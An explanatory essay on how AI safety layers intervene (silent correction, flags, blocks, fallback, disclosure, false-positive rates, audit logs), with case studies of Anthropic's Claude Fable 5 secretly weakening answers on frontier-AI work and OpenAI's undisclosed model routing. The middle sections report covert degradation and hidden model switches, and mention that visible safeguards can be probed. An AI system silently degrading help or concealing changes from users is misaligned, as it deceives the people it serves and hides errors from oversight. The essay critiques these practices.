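# Silent correction or flagged warning: how AI safety layers should intervene

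## What can a safety layer do to an AI output, and who can be told?

A safety layer is software that checks what an AI model reads, writes or does, and steps in when it finds a problem. Vendors sell it as guardrails, content filters or safeguards. It sits outside the model, so a company can add a layer, tighten it or switch it off without retraining the model. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats such measures as part of defence in depth, a strategy in which developers combine safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring after release, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

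Whoever sets up a safety layer has to decide what it does with a bad output and who is told. In a silent correction, the layer changes the output without telling the receiver, meaning the person, program or AI agent that gets the output next. In a visible correction, the layer changes the output and tells the receiver. A flag is a warning attached to an output that the layer passes on unchanged, and a block withholds the output or stops the action.

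### Where the layer sits

A safety layer can check a chatbot at two obvious points, the user's message and the model's reply. Agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email or a database, add two more: the tool call (what the agent proposes to send to a tool) and the tool response (what comes back). Microsoft's Foundry platform offers checks at all four. LangChain's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for a toolkit for building agents, describes checks that run before the agent starts, after it finishes, or around each call to a model or tool. The check may be a fixed rule, such as a pattern that matches card numbers, or a second AI model that judges the text. Rules are faster, cheaper and more predictable, but they miss subtle cases that a model is more likely to catch.

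A safety layer's position matters because the layer can act only on text that passes through it. *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a personal-data filter sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. The filter checks prompts and replies but not the text a model writes into a tool call, so an agent that uses such a call to save a customer's email address to a file saves it unmasked. Microsoft's platform has a different gap. An agent's own guardrail fully replaces the one on the underlying model, so any check the developer forgot to copy across does not run.

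### Seven actions and one leaked card number

Suppose an online shop uses an AI assistant for customer service. A customer asks which card they used to pay for an order. The assistant looks up the wrong record and drafts a reply that contains another customer's full card number.

The layer may pass the draft unchanged. Cloudflare runs a gateway, software that relays requests between a company's programs and an AI model. Its *Set up Guardrails* page lists three settings for each category of harm, Ignore, Flag and Block, and Ignore lets content in that category through. A draft can also pass because nothing checks it. By default, LangChain's detector for card numbers checks users' messages but not the model's replies, which it checks only if a developer turns that option on. If the shop kept the defaults, the customer would see a stranger's card number.

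When the layer flags a number, it still lets the number through, but with a warning. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a reply that arrives in full with two added fields, one recording that the filter detected something and the other that it removed nothing. These fields go to the calling code, the shop's program that sent the request and handles the answer. If the shop's programmers haven't written code to read the fields, the customer sees exactly what they would have seen without the layer.

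Redaction removes the offending part and keeps the rest. The AWS filter has a Mask setting that replaces a detected item with a tag for its type, so the customer would read that the shop had charged {CREDIT_DEBIT_CARD_NUMBER}. LangChain can do the same, or it can replace all but the last four digits with asterisks. A tag in braces makes the removal obvious, but shops often print card numbers with asterisks, so a customer who sees them has no sign that anything intervened. That customer also still sees the last four digits of someone else's card number.

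A rewrite goes further and replaces the old content with new content. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a preview feature that compares a reply with source documents and corrects what does not match. In one example, the model gives an interest rate of 5%, the source gives 4.5%, and the service returns the sentence with the rate changed to 4.5%. Given the right customer's record, a layer of this kind could replace the stranger's card with the correct one. But the shop might well give the layer the same wrong record the assistant looked up, and then the reply would match its source and the layer would have no mismatch to correct.

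Fallback sends a flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how Anthropic does this with its Claude Fable models. When automated checks stop a request in areas such as offensive cybersecurity or biology, the app runs it again on an Opus model. The setting, "Switch models when a message is flagged", is on by default. If it is off, the conversation pauses instead. Those checks do not look for card numbers, and a shop that built its own version would gain little, since the second model would read the same wrong record. Fallback makes much more sense when the danger comes from the model's capability than when it comes from the data the model is given.

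A block withholds the whole reply, including the harmless parts. AWS substitutes a message that the developer wrote in advance. Cloudflare returns an error code, and the shop's program decides what the customer sees. The card number stays private, but the customer's question goes unanswered. Merge, whose software connects agents to outside tools, cancels the tool call and sends the agent an error that names the guardrail. It has no redact option because its guardrails evaluate the call as a whole, and redaction needs a particular stretch of text to replace. Blocks also differ in whether the person they stop can override them. A soft stop allows this, for instance with a "send anyway" button, while a hard stop does not.

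Last, the layer can hold the output for a person to review. In LangChain's sample configuration, an agent needs approval to send an email or delete a database, but not to run a search. If the shop's assistant answers by email, an employee reads the draft first and may notice both the stranger's card number and the faulty lookup behind it. Showing the employee that number is still a leak, though a smaller one. This configuration also decides what to hold by the tool's name alone, so every email has to wait for approval, whatever it contains.

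Some recent designs combine these actions. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents fail, inspect each proposed tool call and either pass it, block it or send the agent corrective feedback so it can retry. When the retries run out, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) criticizes the two-way verdict in most guard models for agents because every case it can't settle is handled the same way, by asking the user. It proposes three verdicts (execute, ask, refuse), so that asking and refusing have different meanings.

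Whatever actions the layer can take, the developer also needs a rule for what happens when the check breaks down or is inconclusive. A layer fails closed if it withholds the output in that case, and fails open if it lets the output through.

### Who finds out

Four parties might learn that the layer acted: the end user, the calling code, the next agent in a chain, and an auditor who reviews the records later. Products often combine the action and the disclosure in one setting, although they are separate choices. The gateway company Kong separates them in its *AI Azure Content Safety Policy*, which sends text to a Microsoft service for checking and lets the administrator choose what the calling code receives.

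| Kong setting | What happens to the output | What the calling code receives |
|---|---|---|
| none (the default) | Blocked | An error with a block message but no name for the check |
| stealth | Blocked | A generic "request forbidden" error |
| verbose | Blocked | An error with the name of the check and the reason |
| continue_on_detection | Passed on unchanged | The normal response, with no sign of a match |

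The first three settings take the same action but disclose different amounts. The fourth looks like a pass to the customer and the calling code, but the gateway logs the match, so only the auditor receives a flag. Another setting controls whether the log keeps the offending text. Kong recommends the two less informative error modes for clients outside the organisation, so that responses do not reveal how its guardrails work. There is a real argument for this, since an attacker who learns which check stopped a request has a better idea of what to change.

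A single intervention can therefore be visible to one party and silent to another. When AWS masks the card number, the customer sees a tag. The calling code also receives the masked text, but the accompanying trace, a record of what the filter found, contains the original number so that the application can use the detection in its own logic. This gives the shop an extra copy of the number it hid from the customer. If the shop has switched on logging of model requests, the log also keeps each request as it was before masking, perhaps with the stranger's record in it.

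LangChain documents a change that is visible only to the model. When a user types a social security number, the layer replaces it with a marked placeholder, which the model can use even in a tool call. The layer restores the real number before the tool runs, so the tool receives no sign that it was ever replaced. In another sample from LangChain's guide, a second model judges each finished reply. If the verdict is "unsafe", the sample code overwrites the reply with a short apology and a request to rephrase. The user can tell that there was a refusal, but the calling code gets an ordinary message that doesn't show whether the refusal came from the layer or the model.

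Within one company, a safety layer can also notify the end user in one product and only the calling code in another. After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Developers who use the same models through the programming interface must set up fallback themselves. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response then identifies the answering model to their code, and the developers decide whether to tell their users.

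Designers also choose how much to tell people. In *Output guardrails* (2024), a decision record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, the team considered whether to tell users which check an answer had failed or only that it had failed one. They chose a single general response, largely to meet the deadline for a pilot, and noted that these messages would not at first get the same design work as other parts of the service. Data-loss prevention, an older kind of software that stops staff from sending out confidential information, already makes notification a separate part of a policy. Microsoft's *Send email notifications and show policy tips for DLP policies* describes how administrators choose who gets an email about a problem and whether a tip appears on the sender's screen.

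Auditors need more information than any of the other parties. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit that works on software security, recommends recording every agent action, the decision to permit or deny it, a short reason and the outcome, in storage that the agent cannot alter. A layer could keep this record without telling anyone else, so calling a layer "silent" is unclear unless we specify who isn't told.

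### How often the layer is wrong

Disclosure matters more because safety layers make mistakes. A layer can treat a harmless output or action as harmful (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Precision is the share of the layer's flags that are correct.

Suppose the shop's assistant produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The layer catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

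- Of the 100 harmful outputs, the layer flags 90 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,900 harmless outputs, it flags 198.
- Precision is 90 / (90 + 198), or 31%.

This layer classifies almost 98% of outputs correctly, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. Harmless outputs are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones. If only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful, the same layer would raise 9 correct flags and about 200 false ones, a precision of 4%. With 1,000 harmful outputs, its precision would be 83%.

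Computer security researchers have long known that where attacks are very rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of the rules that detect intrusions, credits this result to the researcher Axelsson. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a similar table for 100,000 interactions and finds that the same detector's precision varies more than tenfold with the share of attacks. Cutting false positives helps a good deal. But with one attack per thousand interactions, a defence that stops 90% of attacks and only one harmless interaction in a thousand still has a precision of just 47%, which means slightly more than half of the interactions it stops are harmless.

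False alarms are harder to define than the arithmetic implies. *The Exclusion Ratchet* also reports measurements by Yang and colleagues at a real security operations centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were for true attacks, 27% were for failed attempts, and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason. A card-number filter has the same problem. It can detect a card number but not whose it is, so a customer who asks the shop to confirm their own card will set it off.

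Vendors expect such errors and provide a way to look for them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a detect mode, which takes no action but reports what the filter would have caught, so that developers can find false positives and false negatives before enforcing the filter. Kong and Merge suggest the same use for their log-only settings. This is a sensible way to test a layer, but an output containing a card number would still go out during the test.

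If the layer corrects silently, it alters 288 outputs, 198 of them needlessly, and the customers who receive those 198 don't know to complain. If it flags instead, all 10,000 outputs go through unchanged, and the protection depends on the heed rate, the share of correct warnings that receivers act on. At a heed rate of 50%, 45 of the 90 harmful outputs that the layer caught would still do harm, as would the 10 it missed. The heed rate may be low when two in three warnings are wrong, because people respond less and less to alarms that are frequent and mostly false or unimportant, a decline known as alarm fatigue. Should a safety layer risk hidden mistakes or ignored warnings by default, and with which receivers?

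## What happened when AI companies intervened without telling users?

Between September 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each changed how their models answered some users without telling them. People discovered an OpenAI intervention by examining product data, and Anthropic's by reading a 319-page safety document. Anthropic's case is more instructive because the company put the policy in writing, explained why it had hidden the effects, and reversed itself within about two days.

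### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners, but it has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them. Classifiers (AI systems that sort requests by subject) triggered a visible fallback to an Opus model, at that time Opus 4.8, for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Suspected distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, triggered the same fallback.

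Anthropic treated requests aimed at frontier model development differently. Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and longest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and AI chip design. Fable itself still answered these requests, but with its abilities deliberately reduced. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the card's original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. It lists prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning as methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest unchanged.

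Users got no sign that any of this had happened. Anthropic disclosed the policy only in the card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, points out that the launch announcement listed the other subjects and promised a notice at every fallback, but left out model development. People who read the card could learn that some answers would be worse, but had no way to tell which ones.

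Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but some people might ignore the terms, so Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well.

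Criticism began within hours. Some of it was about the restriction itself and would apply just as well to an open refusal. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, who heads the non-profit Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, thought the limits would hold back AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

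Other critics minded the secrecy more. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that "secret sabotage" lent weight to the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology were frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. He asked why the company hadn't used a classifier to downgrade AI research requests too. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons to stop others from building frontier models with Fable, and that its serious mistake was not telling them.

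On June 10 Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers' programs would receive a reason for the refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company also rewrote the system card, which now describes the visible fallback and mentions the earlier safeguard only in its changelog and in a passage on the model's welfare. Readers who want the original wording have to find it in other people's quotations.

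Anthropic kept the restriction. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that the safeguards also stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their AI chips. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert praised the quick change but said it did not fully repair trust.

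### Anthropic's case for silence

In a statement that frb posted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had originally made the safeguards invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard, so Anthropic would have had to make it robust before launch, which takes time. It could aim an invisible one more narrowly, ship it sooner and expect very few false positives. Kong recommends vaguer error messages for outside clients because of the same risk of probing.

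According to this argument, making a check visible can lead to more false positives. Once attackers can probe the check, the developer may have to widen it to stop requests near the edge of the forbidden subject, where many harmless requests also fall. A check that reveals less to attackers can stay narrower and block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic's figures loosely fit this account. In the launch announcement, which Lambert quotes, the company reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. The silent limits were meant to affect 0.03% of traffic. But sessions and traffic are different units, and far more people ask about biology or security than about building frontier models, so visibility explains at most part of the gap.

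*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* accepts that silence probably makes a safeguard harder to defeat, but points out that Anthropic used visible fallback for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful attack seems more dangerous. Anthropic's statement suggests that it chose silence for this category because a robust visible check was not ready in time, which would make silence mainly a way to launch earlier.

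It is also unclear how well silently weakening answers would have worked against the rivals Anthropic had in mind. One commenter on the essay argued that a well-resourced state would soon learn to recognise the weakened answers and treat them as refusals. Another replied that people who had never seen Fable's full-strength work on AI research would struggle to tell the difference. Neither offered measurements. But Anthropic had announced the safeguard in the card, so any competitor who read it had reason to be suspicious.

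### What users could not see

When a company tells users that its safeguard has intervened, people who were wrongly flagged can complain, and their complaints help the company tune its classifier. The essay credits this process with improving Anthropic's earlier safeguards. Under the silent safeguard, people whose harmless requests were flagged got worse answers without knowing there was an error to report. The company also had less reason to fix errors that nobody complained about.

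People may not notice even a change of model. After the reversal, one commenter on the essay was checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper and saw a notice that the model had fallen back to Opus 4.8. The commenter wrote that the work was high quality and that only the notice revealed the switch.

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% covers every affected request, whether or not the safeguard was right to act, so it doesn't show how often the safeguard was wrong. At that rate, about 300 of every million requests would be affected. If the safeguard wrongly acted on one harmless request in 10,000, about 100 of those 300 would be mistakes. The true error rate could be much lower, as Anthropic expected, but users had no way to check.

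Anthropic could still have looked for mistakes itself. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the company stores Fable's prompts and outputs for up to 30 days to run its classifiers. A reviewer could use those records to judge whether a request had concerned frontier model development. The reviewer would have more trouble judging how much the weakened answer had harmed the user, who might have spent days building on it.

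Silent limits also make research results hard to interpret. In Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model completes through a command line, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic reported that 20.9% of Fable's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share their weights, the fallbacks probably account for most of the difference. An outside tester can draw the same inference when fallbacks are visible. If Fable had silently weakened its answers on those tasks, the tester would have seen a lower score with no explanation. One developer who replied to Anthropic's statement noted that visible fallback lets people who run evaluations filter their results by the model that served each prompt.

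Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than one organisation in a thousand, but the doubt spread well beyond them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many AI safety researchers, almost none of whom could tell whether their projects would trigger the limits. Work on safer training methods uses much of the same code as work on more capable models. These researchers were very hesitant to use Fable at all, even though the safeguard may never have affected them.

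The essay also warns that Anthropic could have widened a silent safeguard without anyone outside noticing. Users might have seen Fable get worse at some tasks, but they couldn't have told whether the cause was a broader safeguard or an ordinary decline in the model. Anthropic's consumer terms, which the safeguard enforced, left plenty of room for expansion. They forbid using its services to develop competing products and extend this ban to training any machine-learning models. There is no sign that Anthropic did widen the safeguard, though it lasted only about two days.

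Finally, a hidden change can damage more than intended. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in Mythos 5, along with what Anthropic calls apparent distress. The company tracked the problem and found no increase in apparent distress in the version it launched. But if a similar fault had appeared later, customers would have had trouble telling it from an ordinary bad answer.

### What the reversal cost

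Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. It did not say how many more. Some people already thought the launch safeguards were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman.

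Along with the change, Anthropic gave users ways to report mistakes: a feedback command in its coding tool, a thumbs-down button on the fallback in its apps, and an appeal form for developers. This restored the feedback that the silent version had removed. But the fallbacks still weren't popular. One user complained about having to stop the reply, switch the model back to Fable and try again.

Complaints would have risen even if the classifier had stayed the same, because people could now see its mistakes, so comparing complaint counts before and after the change would not show whether the trade was worthwhile. The harm from each mistake also changed. Someone who gets an unnecessary fallback loses access to the best model for that request, but knows it and can appeal or use another company's model. If the unnecessary limit is silent, they may rely on weakened work for months. More visible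 errors could therefore do less total harm than fewer silent ones, although Anthropic published nothing that would let outsiders calculate this.

### ChatGPT's safety router

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute nine months earlier. Its purpose was quite different, since it wanted to give some people more careful answers.

Many ChatGPT users had grown attached to GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that an update in spring 2025 made the model so flattering that it affirmed destructive emotions, and OpenAI withdrew the update. On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would route conversations showing acute distress to models better suited to them. The announcement described this safety measure publicly but did not tell users when it applied to them.

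On September 27 users found that ChatGPT was moving some of their messages to gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not documented. Lex reports in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that data from the product exposed the switch. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router, which he wrote might switch models mid-chat when the conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said the router chose a model for each message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked.

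Turley's reason for switching models was that some could handle these conversations with extra care. He compared the switch to OpenAI's existing practice of sending difficult questions to models that reason for longer. That is an argument for changing the model, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT should wait for users to ask before telling them. Anthropic had a security argument for silence, but its point about probing has much less force here because most people who are upset are not trying to defeat a classifier.

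Disclosure on request also puts the burden on users, who know the least, because they have to suspect a switch before asking about it. And since the router chose a model for each message separately, the model that answered the question might not have been the one that wrote the suspicious reply.

Some of the objections to Fable's silent limits have better evidence in the case of OpenAI's router. Lex's tests suggested that the router often sent harmless emotional or personal messages to the stricter model, along with questions about the chatbot's persona or awareness. Lex was only one user, however, and OpenAI did not publish an error rate. The router's stated scope had also grown. OpenAI introduced it for acute distress, and less than four weeks later Turley described it as covering sensitive and emotional topics in general.

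Paying customers were angry because they had chosen a model and sometimes got another. One complained of "silent overrides" and a model picker that was "basically UI theater", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*. The complaint holds even if the replacement gave a better answer, because people who compare models or want a consistent tone over a long conversation need to know which model is replying.

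On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The company judged that GPT-5 Instant now did as well on these questions as its slower reasoning model, and began routing sensitive conversations from other non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant instead. As before, ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. In February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model at the centre of the complaints, from ChatGPT.

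By May 2026 OpenAI was also using another method, safety summaries. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short notes on earlier conversations, which a specially trained model writes when it detects a serious risk of suicide, self-harm or violence. ChatGPT can use them to answer later requests more cautiously. In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, its measure of safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors.

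The notes have a real benefit, especially when a request looks innocent without its history. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and reported no meaningful difference in user preference in ordinary chats. But it does not say in the announcement whether users learn that a note has influenced a reply. If they don't, a person whose note is wrong could get unusually guarded answers and not know what to correct. It is also unclear whether the original router still runs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late September and October 2026 cover a new generation of models and do not mention the router.

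### Rerouted programmers

OpenAI again intervened without telling users, this time in its coding product, and then moved to visible notices. It launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* explained that classifiers would look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and that legitimate developers might be affected while the company adjusted them.

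Some users whose requests set off these checks were rerouted to another model. A company statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, explained how to regain access by verifying one's identity. The rerouting began before all users could see it, and OpenAI planned to add notifications to its coding products to tell people when it happened.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes a notice that had appeared in the product by the end of April and a record in the logs of which model answered. Flagged requests went to GPT-5.2, and repeated flags could send all of an account's requests there until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. The post also counts dozens of false positives reported on the product's public code repository. These reports can't be used to estimate an error rate, since people who were correctly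 flagged rarely file them. But they do give OpenAI specific examples of ordinary development work that its classifier mistakes for an attack. Fable's silent safeguard would have cut off this information.

### Serving the user and limiting the user

Fable's silent limits and ChatGPT's router both change the answer without telling the user, but for different purposes. OpenAI wanted to give a distressed person a better reply, and that person might well approve of the switch if they knew about it. Anthropic wanted to give certain developers less useful help, which hardly any of them would approve of.

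Secretly degrading a model's answers raises further objections. Users rely on and pay for work that the company has deliberately weakened. The company also has a conflict of interest when it decides which potential competitors get worse answers. Lambert suspected that the Fable safeguard had more to do with Anthropic's competitive position than with safety. Mowshowitz thought it might be a mixture of the two and considered both motives legitimate. A visible limit would not settle that argument, but the people affected would know about the limit and could take part.

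Good intentions do not remove the other problems. False positives still go unreported. A researcher studying GPT-4o gets misleading results if another model writes some of the replies, however caring those replies are. Well-meant interventions can also expand unnoticed and make people doubt answers that nobody changed. Users also have to take the company's word for its purpose. A ChatGPT user who wants to discuss a sad novel and gets a stricter model may feel limited by a system that OpenAI built to help.

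The companies' written rules for their models only partly address this. In September 2025, OpenAI updated its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with a new approach to refusals called safe completion. Under this approach, a model refuses the unsafe part of a request and helps with the rest where it safely can. OpenAI expected the change to make responses around safety boundaries more transparent, which matters because users who get a partial answer need to know that something was left out.

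But the Spec describes what a model should do, and a router decides which model gets the message. Users discovered the silent switching about two weeks after that update. Turley defended the router by saying that it helped ChatGPT give answers in line with the Spec. Every answer could follow the Spec without the user knowing that another model had written it.

Anthropic's safeguard exposed a similar gap. The company trains Claude towards the values in its constitution, but the silent limits altered the model's abilities while it was answering. Even a model trained to be honest may be unable to disclose a restriction that outside software has placed on it. For users to be told when help is partial in these cases, the rule has to apply to the company that runs the safety layer as well as to the model.

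## Can a silent correction be made auditable?

Some silent corrections work well. Many servers use error-correcting memory, which repairs damaged data before any program reads it. The programs get no notice of these repairs and don't need any, but the hardware counts the repairs, so the server's operators can see when a part is failing.

### How memory corrects itself

A memory chip stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as a tiny electric charge, and a stray particle or a faulty cell can flip it. Error-correcting memory guards against this with extra check bits, each set so that a particular group of positions contains an even number of 1s.

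In a small version, seven positions hold four data bits and three check bits. The first group is positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, the second is 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third is 4, 5, 6 and 7. Suppose the memory stores 0110011 and position 6 flips, which gives 0110001. When a program reads the data, a circuit called the memory controller counts the 1s in each group again. The count is still even in the first group but is now odd in the second and third. Position 6 is the only one in the second and third groups but not the first, so the controller flips it back.

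Server memory typically has eight check bits for every 64 data bits, enough to repair one flipped bit and to detect two. If two have flipped, the controller can't locate them, so it reports an error and the computer usually stops the affected program or shuts down.

The controller also records how many repairs it has made and in which memory module. A module that needs more and more repairs may be about to fail, and a technician can replace it first. Silent correction is harmless here because the controller can work out the right value, it counts its repairs, and someone reads the count. But the controller can still get the value wrong, since three flipped bits can look like one and lead it to "repair" the wrong bit.

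An AI safety layer rarely has access to the right value. Microsoft's groundedness service comes fairly close, since it can change an interest rate to match a source document, but the document may be out of date. A count of the layer's corrections therefore includes both real faults and the layer's own mistakes, and somebody has to separate them.

### MCAS and the pilots

Software on the Boeing 737 MAX made corrections without meeting these conditions. Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward on the wings, which made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres, so it added a program called MCAS to push the nose back down. When a sensor reported a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), MCAS moved the stabiliser, a horizontal surface on the tail. False sensor readings led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019.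 Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how Boeing kept pilots unaware of MCAS. Boeing considered and rejected a cockpit light for the system. A 2014 company email read "With annunciation, failure is minor", but "Without annunciation, failure is major". In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that let MCAS act at lower speeds. Hours later it asked the US aviation regulator, the FAA, for permission to remove MCAS from the crew manual. Boeing's chief technical pilot assured the FAA that the system was "completely transparent to the flight crew", apparently meaning that they would not notice it. The FAA agreed to the removal.

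Boeing has argued that it did not hide MCAS from the FAA or its customers, and it described the system to Southwest Airlines in 2014. But the information didn't reach most of the pilots flying the aircraft.

MCAS also could not reliably determine the correct angle of attack, because it used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. A Boeing engineer asked in 2015 whether this made it vulnerable to a single failure, but the company did not change the design. On the flight before the first crash, MCAS activated on the same aircraft. That flight landed safely, but the crew had never heard of MCAS, so they could hardly report that it was malfunctioning.

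Silence was only one of the causes. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors for the first crash. The rejected light would have come on when MCAS failed to activate, so it would not have signalled a false activation. Boeing also sent airlines a message about MCAS in November 2018, four months before the second crash. Knowing about the system was not enough, because pilots had to work out what was happening very quickly while several other alarms sounded. Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds, but one test pilot in its simulator had taken more than ten and judged the result catastrophic.

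Nadine Sarter and David Woods described this kind of hazard in the 1990s in their research on how pilots work with cockpit computers. They called such automation "strong and silent" because it can do a great deal by itself but gives its operators little sign of what it is doing. They found that it often surprised even experienced pilots, who had lost track of which mode it was in.

Silent automation can also hide a problem until it is too large to handle smoothly. In 1985, one engine of a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings level by turning the controls further and further to one side. When the captain disconnected it, the aircraft rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. A rising repair count would give a memory technician time to act, whereas nothing drew this crew's attention to how much the autopilot was correcting.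 They could have seen the control wheel turning, but they were busy with the engine.

### Faults that became permanent

Silent correction can do slower damage by keeping developers from learning about their mistakes. Internet software long followed the robustness principle, that programs should be strict in what they send and tolerant in what they accept. In one official version, programs were also supposed to silently discard faulty input when in doubt. The principle helped early networks run despite imperfect software and ambiguous specifications.

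*Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), an Internet Architecture Board document, explains how this tolerance went wrong. If receivers quietly accept a malformed message, the developer of the program that sent it has no reason to fix the program. New programs then have to tolerate the same fault to communicate with the old ones. Eventually the fault becomes an unofficial part of the standard.

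Workarounds can have the same effect. Their example comes from TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Some servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty optional field, which the standard allowed. These servers were so common that client developers had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug.

Thomson and Schinazi recommend that programs treat unexpected input as a fatal error and explain the error to the sender. A developer whose new program fails at once will usually look for the cause. Thomson and Schinazi credit detailed error messages in QUIC, a newer internet protocol, with helping developers improve their software.

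There are good reasons not to do this everywhere. The advice assumes that developers can update their software, but on many devices they can't. A server that replies to every faulty message from unknown senders may help attackers flood someone else with traffic. Strict rules can also be so disruptive that people ignore them. The protocol that directs traffic between networks originally required a router to reset its connection after an invalid update, but many operators handled such updates more gently. A later standard formalized their practice, with precise rules for each kind of error. The Board's approval of the document was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that its advice applied so widely.

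A safety layer could entrench faults in the same way. If it silently repairs a recurring error in a model's replies, the model's developers have less reason to fix the error, and the product comes to depend on the layer. The fault then reappears in any output the layer doesn't check, such as the text an agent writes into a tool call. The developers could avoid this by regularly reviewing a count of corrections, even if users never saw it.

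### What a log entry must hold

A count of interventions can show that a safety layer is acting more often, but a reviewer must be able to reconstruct each intervention to find out whether it was right. For example, if a bank's assistant drafts a reply with an interest rate of 5% and the safety layer silently changes it to 4.5%, the reviewer must be able to reconstruct that change.

| What the log records | In this case | Why the reviewer needs it |
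|---|---|---|
| Original output | The reply with 5% | To see what the layer objected to |
| Changed output | The reply with 4.5% | To see what the customer read |
| Rule and its version | Source check, version 12 | Another version might have left the reply alone |
| Evidence | The rate sheet and its date | The sheet may have been out of date |
| Score and threshold | 0.83, with action at 0.80 | To see how close the decision was |
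| Time and request number | 14:02 on March 3 | To find the rest of the conversation |
| Model that answered | Its name and version | To separate the model's faults from the layer's |
| Who was told | The calling code, but not the customer | To see who had a chance to object |

Leaving out even one of these can make an error impossible to diagnose. If the log holds only the changed reply, the reviewer sees an ordinary sentence about a 4.5% rate, with no sign that the layer changed it. If the log holds the original and changed replies but not the rate sheet, the reviewer can see that the layer acted but not whether it was right.

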